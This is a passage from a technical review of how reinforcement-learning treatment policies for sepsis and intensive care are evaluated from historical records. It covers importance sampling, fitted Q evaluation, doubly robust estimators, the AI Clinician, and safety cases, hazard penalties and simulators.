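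The weights also depend on π_b, which nobody recorded, so statisticians have to estimate it, either by counting how often clinicians chose each action in each state or by training a classifier to predict their choices. Small errors in these estimates multiply across steps. If the estimated probabilities for one patient are 10% too low at all 18 steps, her weight comes out nearly seven times too large.

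### Methods that accept some bias

Ordinary importance sampling is unbiased, so its estimates would be right on average over many datasets, but any single estimate can still be very wrong. When Gottesman and colleagues applied unweighted methods to their sepsis policy, whose true value had to lie between −100 and 100, some estimates were off by many orders of magnitude.

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

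$$\hat{V}_{WIS} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The result is a weighted average of rewards that patients really had, so it can't leave their range. However, this introduces some bias. With a single patient, the weight cancels and the estimate is just her reward, which reflects the doctors' policy and not the new one. The bias shrinks as the effective sample size grows, so the method is consistent, meaning that it approaches the right answer with enough data. Its variance is lower than before but still high, and in a small sample WIS can look stable while it depends on a handful of patients.

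A related method multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to the moment the patient received it. This per-decision weighting helps when rewards arrive throughout treatment. It helps much less when the only reward is survival at the end, because that reward is still multiplied by every ratio. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which proposes a sepsis system built on simulated patients, uses per-decision weighting with changes in an organ-failure score as the reward. It also caps each step's ratio at 10. A cap reduces the influence of patients whose treatment best represents the new policy, which lowers the variance of the estimate but also biases it.

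Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids multiplying ratios. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that a patient in state s can expect if she receives treatment a now and the new policy chooses everything afterwards. The procedure begins with a rough guess and improves it in rounds. For each recorded step, from state s to the next state s′, the computer calculates a target

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s')\, \hat{Q}(s', a')$$

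and then fits a new version of Q to all the targets. After many rounds, the estimated value of the policy is the average of Q over patients' starting states, using the treatments the policy would give there. Every recorded step contributes, including steps from patients who disagreed with the policy later, so the variance is much lower than that of importance sampling. The bias can be large, though. If doctors rarely gave a treatment in some state, the fitted Q for it is an extrapolation from other cases, and the next round passes the error back to earlier states.

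Tang and Wiens compared four evaluation methods in a simulated sepsis task, where they could check the estimates against the truth. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) consistently ranked the candidate policies most accurately, but it was slow, so they suggest discarding weak candidates with a faster method and running FQE on the rest. Their result is good evidence that FQE can rank policies when its assumptions hold, but a simulator can't show how well it works when real hospital records leave information out.

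Methods that build a model of how patients change, then run the policy on simulated patients, have a similar weakness. Gottesman and colleagues' model estimated their policy's value at about 70, while the doctors' policy had a value of about 30. A value of 50 would mean that every patient survived, so the model was predicting no deaths and much shorter stays in intensive care.

Doubly robust estimation combines a fitted model with importance weights. For a single decision, the formula is

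$$\hat{V}_{DR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{V}(s_i) + w_i\left(r_i - \hat{Q}(s_i, a_i)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the model's prediction of how the patient would do under the new policy. The second corrects it with the model's errors on recorded patients. For example, the new policy might give a vasopressor to all 100 patients above. The model predicts 90% survival with treatment, or 18 of the 20 patients who were treated, but only 16 survived. Each has a weight of 5, so the correction is 5 × (16 − 18)/100, or minus ten points, and the estimate is 80%. If the model had been right and the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged zero and the weights wouldn't have mattered. The method therefore works if either the model or the weights are correct. For a sequence of decisions, it applies the same correction at each step.

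This makes the bias smaller than FQE's when the weights are good, and the variance smaller than importance sampling's when the model is good. A weighted version, which normalises the weights as WIS does, reduces the variance further but adds some bias. If only 25 patients have any weight, though, there is little data to correct a bad model. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, the weighted doubly robust method seemed to favour the learned policy over the doctors. That advantage disappeared when they used a weighted method without a model, so the model may have overestimated the learned policy's value. The method without a model gave its highest rating to a policy of never giving any fluid or vasopressor, because the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need neither. Few policies for treating sepsis are more obviously bad, so this is a serious problem even for the modest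 claim that past records can rule out bad policies.

### Guarantees with a stated probability

A point estimate doesn't show how wrong it might be, so some researchers seek a lower bound, a figure computed from historical data that the policy's true value will exceed with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) calls this problem high-confidence off-policy evaluation. *Lecture 14* of a Stanford course (Brunskill, 2020) explains that the method converts the records into independent unbiased estimates, then applies a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value.

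The simplest such theorem is Hoeffding's inequality. If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and no weighted reward can be larger than b, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$V^{\pi_e} \geq \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the policy that agrees with doctors 80% of the time at each of 18 steps, each of the 180 matching patients has a weight of 1/0.018, or about 55, so b is 55. With 10,000 patients and 95% confidence, the term after the minus sign is about 0.68. If the policy's estimated survival rate were 80%, the lower bound on survival would be only 12%. Reducing the margin to five percentage points would require records from about 1.8 million patients. Other inequalities give tighter bounds, but any valid bound has to loosen when so few patients match.

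In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh turned such bounds into a rule for releasing policies. The user chooses a minimum acceptable performance and a confidence level δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ. A hospital could set the minimum at its doctors' current results. This is close to what a safety test should do, and the algorithm can also reject every candidate. But the guarantee accounts only for chance in which patients entered the database. If sicker patients got higher doses for reasons that nobody recorded, the bound can be wrong however many patients there are.

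Many teams use the bootstrap instead. They draw thousands of new samples from their patient records, with replacement, and take a low percentile of the resulting estimates as the bound. This gives narrower intervals but no strict guarantee, and it fails when the weights are very uneven. If one patient has almost all the weight, about 63% of the new samples include her and give nearly the same answer. Drawing more samples makes the calculation smoother but adds no new patients.

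### The AI Clinician

The best-known use of these methods is the original study of the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi, Badawi, Gordon and Faisal published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They developed the policy on 80% of the patients in MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. They validated it on the other 20%, then tested it on the larger set of admissions from elsewhere in the country. They used clustering to assign every four-hour block of a patient's record to one of 750 states.

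The reward was survival after 90 days. In a later defence of the work, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain that they didn't reward changes in blood pressure or urine output, which respond to treatment within hours, because trials have shown that improving such short-term measures can worsen long-term survival. The choice makes medical sense, but it makes evaluation harder, because when the reward arrives only at the end, whole sequences of recorded decisions have to match the policy's.

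The developers limited the policy to actions that clinicians took relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This limit protects against wild extrapolation, but 5% is a low threshold for evaluation. An action that clinicians take 5% of the time multiplies a patient's weight in the evaluation by 20, and two such actions multiply it by 400.

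The AI Clinician's developers checked their model of how patients change by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' own policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and the average length of a trajectory also matched almost exactly. But this check covers the treatments that produced the data, where any reasonable model should do well. It gives much less assurance about the doses on which the AI Clinician and the doctors disagree.

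The team then estimated the policy's value with WIS and bootstrapped bounds, and concluded that its decisions were on average more valuable than the clinicians'. The policy recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and mostly low doses of vasopressors. In Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton reported that the system matched or beat the human decision 98% of the time. The records contain no correct answers to compare with, so that figure can only describe estimated values, not the share of patients who would have done as well or better.

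Some readers took the study's other result, lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommended ones, as evidence from the system's use. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, a review, reports that mortality was significantly lower when prescribers "followed the AI Clinician's suggestions", but these prescribers had treated their patients years before the system existed. Komorowski and colleagues also point out a flaw in the plot of this result, which averaged the dose difference over each patient's stay. A patient who got a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. Gottesman and colleagues found that random doses produced a similar curve.

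In 2019 the developers described the study as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. They acknowledged that their estimator and its bootstrap interval might both be biased, and they called for prospective testing. They argued that their methods were the best available for the purpose at the time, which seems fair. The study showed that one could learn a detailed dosing policy from records and obtain an estimate in its favour, but it did not establish how reliable that estimate was.

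### Keeping a policy close to the data

Policies learned from records tend to overvalue rare treatments. The standard algorithm, Q-learning, repeatedly picks the action with the highest estimated value. When few patients received an action, its estimate is noisy, and the algorithm tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high by chance. In a clinical example, Gottesman and colleagues found that their policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost none of these patients had gone untreated, and those treated aggressively often died, so minimal treatment looked better.

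Conservative offline learning counters this tendency. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEN*, used one form of it, conservative Q-learning, for a policy that sets the calories, protein and water that intensive-care patients receive through a feeding tube. The algorithm minimises

$$L = L_{Bellman} + \alpha\left(E_{s \sim D,\, a \in A}[Q(s,a)] - E_{(s,a) \sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

L_Bellman is the usual error in the estimated values. The first term in brackets is the average value that the algorithm assigns to all actions, and the second is the average for actions that clinicians took. Minimising the difference lowers the value of unusual actions relative to common ones, and α controls the strength of this effect. Other methods restrict the policy to actions that the data support, or directly penalise it for departing from the probabilities with which clinicians chose each action. The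 AI Clinician's developers used a simple form of restriction.

Tan and colleagues trained their policy on more than 11,000 patients and estimate a mortality of 18.8% under it, against 22.8% under clinicians. They derived the first figure from the relationship between estimated values and observed death rates, so it is only as reliable as the policy's estimated value. They also found that patients were more likely to die when their feeding differed more from the policy's targets, whereas differences from a random policy showed no such association. This comparison makes it less likely that the result is a simple artefact of the kind Gottesman and colleagues found in sepsis, but the patients who are hard to feed may still be those who would have died anyway.

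Conservative learning can't correct a misleading record. The penalty favours treatments that were common, and a common treatment can have a misleading association with survival. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) gives the example of doctors who stop vasopressors because a dying patient has moved to comfort care, a reason the database doesn't label. Conservative learning also doesn't guarantee enough overlap for evaluation, because small differences at each step still multiply. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, a conservatively trained policy had an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, and the largest weight was almost 10^15.

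Restricting a policy also limits how much it can improve on clinicians' decisions. If the restriction is strong enough, the policy copies the clinicians. Its value is then easy to estimate from ordinary survival figures, but there is no reason to adopt it.

### Using one estimator to choose and to judge

Developers often use off-policy evaluation to choose a policy as well as to report its value. In the procedure Tang and Wiens describe, developers split the records in two, train many candidate policies on one part, estimate each candidate's value on the other, and keep the one with the highest estimate. This is sensible, but the winning estimate will tend to be too high. Suppose 300 policies all have a true survival rate of 80%, and each estimate comes from 180 matching patients. If the errors were independent, the best of the 300 would appear to have a survival rate of about 89%. Real candidates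 are evaluated on the same patients, so their errors are similar, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't eliminate it.

*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* followed this pattern for patients waking from general anaesthesia. Its developers built 300 models and compared the 95% lower bound for the best policy with the 95% upper bound for clinicians. On a scale from −1 to 1, the policy's bound was higher in both internal validation (0.185 against −0.406) and a separate test set (0.506 against 0.154). A 95% bound protects against chance for one policy named in advance, but if 300 poor candidates each had a 5% chance of passing, about 15 would pass. The test-set result is more convincing because luck in choosing the policy on one set of patients shouldn't carry over to another.

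Developers can also arrive at a favourable result, even unintentionally, through their choice of reward and evaluation method. *Position* (2024), which calls for a reassessment of the field, reports more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset. The algorithms' performance varied significantly with the evaluation metric and the problem setup, and random policies sometimes did better than learned ones. A single favourable estimate is therefore weak evidence unless the team fixed these choices beforehand or shows that the result holds when they change.

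### Current practice in sepsis

Recent studies use several estimators and increasingly publish diagnostics. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) scored policies with three standard metrics on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* used WIS, FQE and a weighted doubly robust estimator, and its policy scored higher than clinicians on all three. This agreement is encouraging, but it would be more so if the methods didn't all rely on the same records and the same assumption about confounding, which means they can fail together. A thesis from the University of California, *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, reported less favourable results. Three ways of learning from clinicians' records produced medically plausible policies, but the estimates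 varied too much, and their confidence intervals overlapped too far, to distinguish the policies.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) evaluated its sepsis policy using a reward that combined mortality with changes in an organ-failure score. The evaluation applied weighted importance sampling (WIS) to 6,928 held-out MIMIC-IV patients, with 10,000 bootstrap samples. Both numbers are respectable for the field, but the estimate effectively draws on fewer patients than were held out.

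The effective sample size can be far smaller than the number of patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports diagnostics for policies tested on 500 held-out patients. The effective sample size was 500 for the clinicians' own policy, as it must be, but 1.0 for a policy learned by a neural network. One patient had a weight of 499.9 out of a total of 500, even though the researchers had capped each step's ratio at 20, which affected nearly 18% of the steps. A WIS estimate for that policy is in effect one patient's outcome. The researchers note that FQE doesn't depend on these weights and say that the values they report are not estimates of changes in mortality.

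In the stroke study, researchers used such diagnostics to reject a result. They cite a common rule that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the patients, and theirs was 48 times smaller than that minimum. They also required FQE and a weighted doubly robust estimate to agree to within 0.02, but the gap was 0.055. When they changed the reward to remove some of the confounding, the gap fell to 0.007. Passing this agreement check is only mildly reassuring, because a doubly robust estimate starts from a fitted model and stays close to it when the weights are capped.

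Other researchers try to fill in the missing outcomes. Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) propose using large language models to annotate records with what would probably have happened under treatments that patients did not receive. Experts can do this too, but their time is expensive. The annotations may well improve an estimate where the model's medical knowledge is good. But for dosing questions on which doctors disagree, they fill the gap in the data with an opinion.

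Off-policy evaluation works much better when a policy changes fewer decisions. Suppose a policy changes only the first vasopressor decision and leaves the other 17 to the doctors. The ratio is then 1 at every later step. If doctors already chose the recommended dose 20% of the time, 2,000 of 10,000 patients match, and the estimated survival rate has a margin of error of less than two percentage points either way. Clinicians can also list their reasons for one decision more completely than for eighteen, which makes the assumption about confounding easier to defend. Frequent rewards also help. Gottesman and colleagues contrast sepsis with glucose control in diabetes, where a policy can receive a reward at every step for keeping the patient's glucose in range. They advise using records to find small changes to existing practice that are worth exploring further, and limiting policies to treatments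 that doctors have tried.

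## The view that unsafe actions should be ruled out by design

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would do on average, which can hide harm to some of them. Suppose that, in every 1,000 patients, a new sepsis policy would save 30 who now die but kill 10 others by giving the largest dose of vasopressor when their blood pressure is already high. Its estimated value would be higher than that of current care, because 20 more patients would survive. Safety engineers would still reject it, work out how a patient with high blood pressure could receive that dose, and change the system to prevent it. In their view, developers should list the ways a system could hurt someone, forbid or penalise the actions that lead there, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers can do much of this work before the system treats anyone, and without knowing how the policy would affect mortality.

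### Arguing that a system is safe

Engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard. For example, a vasopressor overdose is a hazard, and a resulting stroke is the harm. Engineers set out their reasoning in a safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case is often drawn as a tree. The top claim might be that the risk of giving vasopressors for sepsis is under control. Below it are claims about each hazard, and each branch should end in evidence, such as a test result. A regulator can then see which claims lack evidence.

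*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) sketches such a tree. Traditional safety cases depend on engineers predicting how a system will behave, which is hard if the system keeps learning. Bragg and Habli therefore divide the claim that a system is "acceptably safe" into claims that its current configuration is safe, that it can change its behaviour safely, and that it can otherwise move safely into a fail-safe state. They give the structure of the argument without the evidence. They also warn that engineers can't foresee every way a learning system might fail, and that too many restrictions could make it less safe by preventing the right action. The sepsis studies that followed examined frozen policies, which are easier to analyse because their rules no longer change.

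### Sudden changes of dose

The first of these studies examined a single hazard, abrupt changes in vasopressor dose. Noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a change in dose acts quickly. A sharp drop in dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. Clinicians therefore adjust the dose gradually, but a policy that bases each dose only on the patient's current state may change it abruptly.

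*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) adapted a published method and tested the resulting policy on the records of 2,160 patients. The policy recommended changing the vasopressor dose from zero to the highest level, or back, in one step for 35% of patients, whereas clinicians had made such a change for 2.6%. The policy had still passed the usual checks. Its estimated value was higher than the clinicians', and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

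The team then added the change since the previous dose to the patient's state, so that the policy could take it into account. They also added a term to the quantity that the algorithm minimises:

$$\lambda_2 \max\left(|V_{change}| - 0.75,\ 0\right)$$

V_change is the recommended dose minus the previous dose, in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and λ₂ sets the strength of the penalty. Changes of up to 0.75 incur no penalty. The modified policy recommended an abrupt change in 7.9% of patients, a large improvement but still three times the clinicians' rate. Its estimated reward was 8.07, compared with 10.9 for the first policy and 7.16 for clinicians, so about three-quarters of the apparent advantage over clinicians disappeared. These estimates come from a fitted model and may be wrong. Even so, the policy with the most dangerous dose changes had received the highest score, which supports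 the engineers' complaint about averages.

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, traced the same hazard, a sudden dose change, through the whole treatment process. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant went through the workflow step by step, using guidewords such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect" to ask what could go wrong. They found 19 possible causes. Only five concerned the design of the model, such as a coarse reward or unsuitable training data. Others included a kinked line, a nurse's calculation error, test results from the wrong patient, and a doctor accepting a bad recommendation because it came from a computer. Testing the policy alone would miss most of these causes. In the proposed workflow, doctors choose a dose before they see the recommendation, so that a later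 study can measure how much it influences them.

The resulting safety case develops the argument for this one hazard and usefully marks the branches for fluids and other vasopressor hazards as unfinished. A weakness of the finished branch is that it requires sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice" without giving a number. Jia and colleagues accept 8% of patients as close enough to the clinicians' 3%, but it is unclear what result would have failed.

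### The four hazards of the AI Clinician

The York engineers next worked with the Imperial team on the AI Clinician. They used AMLAS, a process whose six stages are defining the system's scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Jia had identified a basic problem with the system, which had no hard-coded rule to stop it from making obviously dangerous decisions. The post compares such decisions to a self-driving car reversing into a wall.

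Doctors disagree about the best dose for many sepsis patients, but they agree more readily that extreme doses are unsafe. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses expert opinion and earlier research to define four unsafe scenarios, two of underdosing and two of overdosing. In the table, blood pressure is mean arterial pressure. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether the patient has enough fluid. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

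| Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | Decision points with this condition | Share where clinicians made the unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
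| Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15 and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe choices than clinicians in three scenarios. The difference in the third row, which had few cases, was not statistically significant. The significance test treats decisions as independent, although many came from the same patients, so it probably overstates the certainty of the other differences.

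The team then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a clinician in the training data had made one of the unsafe choices. They chose 30 by trial and error. Clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe choices across 984,269 decision points. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 and the retrained version 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians but only 6% fewer than the original system.

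A lower count doesn't necessarily mean safer treatment, because some choices in these categories may have been right. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated when patients had less organ failure and lower lactate, so they may have judged that these patients could tolerate it. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure. The data probably also included dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, despite attempts to exclude them.

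The comparison also uses situations that arose under the clinicians' treatment. It shows what the AI Clinician would recommend for a patient whose blood pressure had already fallen to 50, but not how often the system's own earlier doses would let it fall that far.

Festor and colleagues conclude that they improved safety without substantially reducing performance. Their estimated policy values were 99.5 for the original system, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. Some drop was inevitable because the new reward included penalties, but the estimates are too odd to show whether performance fell substantially. If the reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, a value of 0 would mean that about half of the clinicians' patients died, when only about 22% did. The hazard counts are easier to interpret because anyone with the records and the policy can check them without estimating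 a missing outcome.

### Penalties, limits and blocks

A penalty discourages an unsafe action without forbidding it. Let r be the ordinary reward at each step, and let c be 1 for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. With a penalty of λ points, the algorithm maximises

$$E\left[\sum_t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\right]$$

An alternative is to limit the expected number of unsafe actions per patient:

$$\max_{\pi} E\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

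A hard block simply removes the unsafe actions from the choices available in a given state.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with very low blood pressure, each patient needs one treatment decision. The algorithm gains 100 points if a patient survives and loses 100 if the patient dies, so each percentage point of survival is worth two points. For 100 of these patients, the records make it look as if withholding treatment raises survival from 70% to 90%, because doctors tended to withhold it from people who were otherwise well. This false benefit is worth 40 points per patient. With a 30-point penalty for withholding treatment, the algorithm still gains 10 points for each of the 100 patients it leaves untreated. With a limit of 0.05 unsafe actions per patient, it will leave 50 of them untreated, the most the limit allows. With a hard block on withholding treatment, it must treat all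 1,000.

Raising the penalty to 50 would also work here, but developers would have to know how large the false benefit was. With a limit on expected cost, they don't have to choose a penalty, but a system can meet the limit on average even if every violation falls on one small group. Zhao notes that such limits may be inadequate when a rare violation is severe, and suggests that action-level guardrails and clinician authority may be necessary.

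*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) describes a separate program, called a shield, that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it is not on the list of safe actions for that state. This could be more precise than retraining the AI Clinician, which might group patients with blood pressures of 53 and 58 into the same state and so give them the same recommendation. A shield that reads the current blood pressure can handle them differently.

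But a block can cause harm if its rule doesn't suit the patient or its measurements are wrong. A rule against high vasopressor doses above a blood pressure of 95 could harm a patient with a brain haemorrhage who needs that pressure, and a faulty sensor could trigger the rule at the wrong time. Bragg and Habli saw this danger in excessive restrictions. For an advisory system, a sensible compromise is to block the recommendation but leave the doctor free to give the dose. An automatic pump needs a safe fallback instead, and stopping the drug isn't always safe.

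Blocking unsafe actions also can't replace a good reward, because the policy still chooses among the permitted actions. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) examined the risk of rewarding pain relief alone and found that policies also rewarded for survival were associated with lower mortality in past records. Adjusting the reward can also replace one fault with another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes how a system that reviews prescriptions may ask too few questions and miss a kidney problem, while one trained to avoid missing problems may request every available test and delay care.

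### What an estimated 78% fall in mortality means

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits expected safety penalties and uses a "guardian" to classify combinations of patient state and dose as well or poorly supported by the records. The method limits how often the policy can enter poorly supported combinations. Unlike conservative Q-learning, it is also meant to prevent a series of ordinary doses from leading to an unusual state. The sepsis version adds limits intended to keep oxygen saturation at 92% or more and urine output at 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour or more.

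The team tested it on data from 18,923 intensive-care stays. For a policy trained in a simulated environment with the oxygen and urine limits, adding the guardian raised the average reward from about 8 to 111, compared with 73 for standard care. This is good evidence that the guardian can keep a policy out of parts of a simulator where the predictions make little sense.

The 78% figure compares an estimated mortality of 1.38% under the new policy with 6.32% under standard care. Yan and colleagues estimated the policy's mortality by starting with the states of test patients, letting the policy choose doses, and predicting each next state from similar cases in the records. They counted a death only if the simulated patient reached a "dead" state before the simulation ended. No patient received treatment under the policy.

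The policy had also trained in a simulator of the same kind. If such a simulator overestimates the benefit of a dose, the policy learns to recommend that dose, and the evaluation then repeats the error, making the policy look more successful than it is. The simulator also reproduces any confounding in the records.

The simulator's patient state has 13 features, including oxygen levels, urine output and age, but not blood pressure, even though one of the two treatments is a drug for raising it. All four of the AI Clinician's hazards are defined partly by blood pressure, so none of them can be tested in this simulator. The 78% therefore measures how much better the policy does under the simulator's assumptions and is not an estimate of lives saved.

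The method's mathematical guarantees don't remove this problem. Under stated conditions, they bound the error from learning the simulator from a finite number of records, but they don't cover confounding. The safety limits also apply to averages, so an individual patient's oxygen saturation could still fall below 92%.

Formal verification, which Gross applied to a sepsis model built from about 17,000 patient records, has a similar limitation. It calculates the exact probability of an event under a policy instead of estimating it from a sample. Gross trained a policy that achieved the highest survival probability possible in the model. Further analysis showed that the policy relied mainly on previous doses and less on the patient's changing condition. The calculation is exact only for the model, whose own probabilities are estimated from the records.

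### Simulators as test benches

Even an imperfect simulator lets engineers create dangerous situations on purpose. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. In AMLAS-RL, developers plan how the system will learn and how they will test it, instead of preparing fixed datasets for training and testing. A separate team writes verification tests that the developers don't see.

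The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60% of trials, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of trials. In 500 random trials it met all three requirements, succeeding 60.8% of the time and averaging 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team then ran 250 trials that started close to an obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two requirements. An equivalent test for a sepsis policy would simulate many patients whose blood pressure is already collapsing when the trials begin. But the result would depend on whether the simulated patients respond to drugs as real ones do, which is much harder to establish than how a small vehicle moves.

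Diabetes is the strongest medical example of simulation, because researchers understand the relationship between insulin and glucose fairly well. The UVA/Padova simulator represents 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children with type 1 diabetes. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal tests of automated insulin controllers. Developers could use the results to support an application to begin human studies, but still had to run those studies. A continuous glucose sensor also gives a reading about every five minutes, so an error in the simulator's short-term predictions soon shows up in a real patient.

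Anaesthesia is another favourable case. Moore and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning controller for the anaesthetic propofol on simulated patients, then tested it in healthy volunteers. The controller adjusted the dose to keep an index of brain activity near a target. This was direct evidence that a policy trained in simulation could control the index in people. But a small volunteer study lasting hours can't show how often rare complications would occur in surgical patients, and the index could be measured almost immediately, unlike survival after sepsis.

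The FDA's 2023 guidance covers physiological closed-loop devices, which measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically. The agency treats simulation as one part of the evidence for these devices. It also recommends that developers consider hazards such as faulty sensors and plan a fallback mode for when automatic control is no longer safe. These recommendations fit an insulin or propofol controller better than an advisory system such as the AI Clinician.

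Sepsis has no comparable simulator. Festor and colleagues cite the lack of a high-performance simulator as one reason they had to rely on expert opinion and the literature to define unsafe doses. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *MedGym*. They combine simplified equations for physiology with neural networks fitted to intensive-care records to build simulators for individual patients, groups of similar patients and a whole population.

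The simulator's accuracy depends heavily on whose data it uses. For one test patient, the normalised squared error was 0.31 when the simulator was fitted to that patient's entire record, but 0.85 for the population version. A hospital doesn't have a new patient's entire record in advance. MedGym also reports safety separately from effectiveness. When policies trained on groups of similar patients could choose the timing of treatment, the average organ-failure score improved slightly, from 7.23 to 7.16, but the share of time with lactate below a safety threshold fell from 91% to 88%. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients, so they are more useful as an illustration of why safety and effectiveness need separate measures than as evidence for or against letting policies choose the timing.

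### Harms that nobody listed

The main objection to this approach is that engineers can only rule out harms they have thought of. The conditions in the AI Clinician's four scenarios cover about 16% of the decision points in its data. At the other 84%, the policy could not have made any of the listed mistakes, whatever dose it recommended. If slightly too much vasopressor at ordinary blood pressures gradually damaged patients' organs, the hazard count would not change. A simulator would not show the damage either unless its equations or data included that effect.

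Medical disagreement also limits the list. When Jia and colleagues applied their guidewords to vasopressors, they left out "early" because researchers were still studying whether to start treatment earlier. They couldn't reasonably call early treatment a hazard without knowing whether it was harmful. But a sepsis policy is supposed to improve the timing and size of ordinary doses. These are the decisions doctors most need help with, and the method is least useful for them.

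Safety engineers don't generally claim otherwise. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and name other hazards a finished system should address, such as giving fluids to patients with heart failure. They also left AMLAS's deployment stage for later. The University of York post describes the next step as a test in a realistic mock intensive-care unit, where researchers could observe whether clinicians trusted the system and how they responded to its advice. Such a test can reveal dangerous interactions between doctors and the program without putting patients at risk, but not unknown effects of the recommended doses.

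## The view that a policy should learn on patients inside a designed experiment

Safety rules can stop a policy from giving a dangerous dose, but they can't show which of two ordinary doses is better. To learn that, somebody has to give both and compare the results. Doctors already treat similar patients differently, but they seldom record why. Some researchers therefore want the policy to choose treatments, partly at random, in an experiment that limits the options and records the probability of each choice. Most of these researchers work on phone messages that encourage healthy behaviour.

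### What randomisation adds

Suppose an app can send a patient a reminder to brush her teeth. It sends one with probability 0.6 in weeks when she has been brushing badly and 0.3 in weeks when she has been brushing well. A reminder adds 10 seconds of brushing, from 40 to 50 seconds in bad weeks and from 100 to 110 in good weeks. Over 100 decisions in each kind of week, she brushes for an average of 70 seconds after a reminder and 78 seconds without one, so the reminders seem to do harm.

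The app knows the probabilities it used, so analysts can correct this. Let A be 1 if the app sent a reminder at decision t and 0 if it did not, let π be the probability of sending one, and let R be the brushing time. The estimated effect over n decisions is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\frac{A_t R_t}{\pi_t} - \frac{(1-A_t)R_t}{1-\pi_t}\right]$$

In the example this gives the true effect, 80 − 70 = 10 seconds. The method is importance weighting again, but nobody has to estimate the weights. There is no unmeasured confounding of the treatment choice, because the app's choice depends only on the recorded state and a random number. Overlap is also guaranteed as long as the app never uses a probability of 0 or 1.

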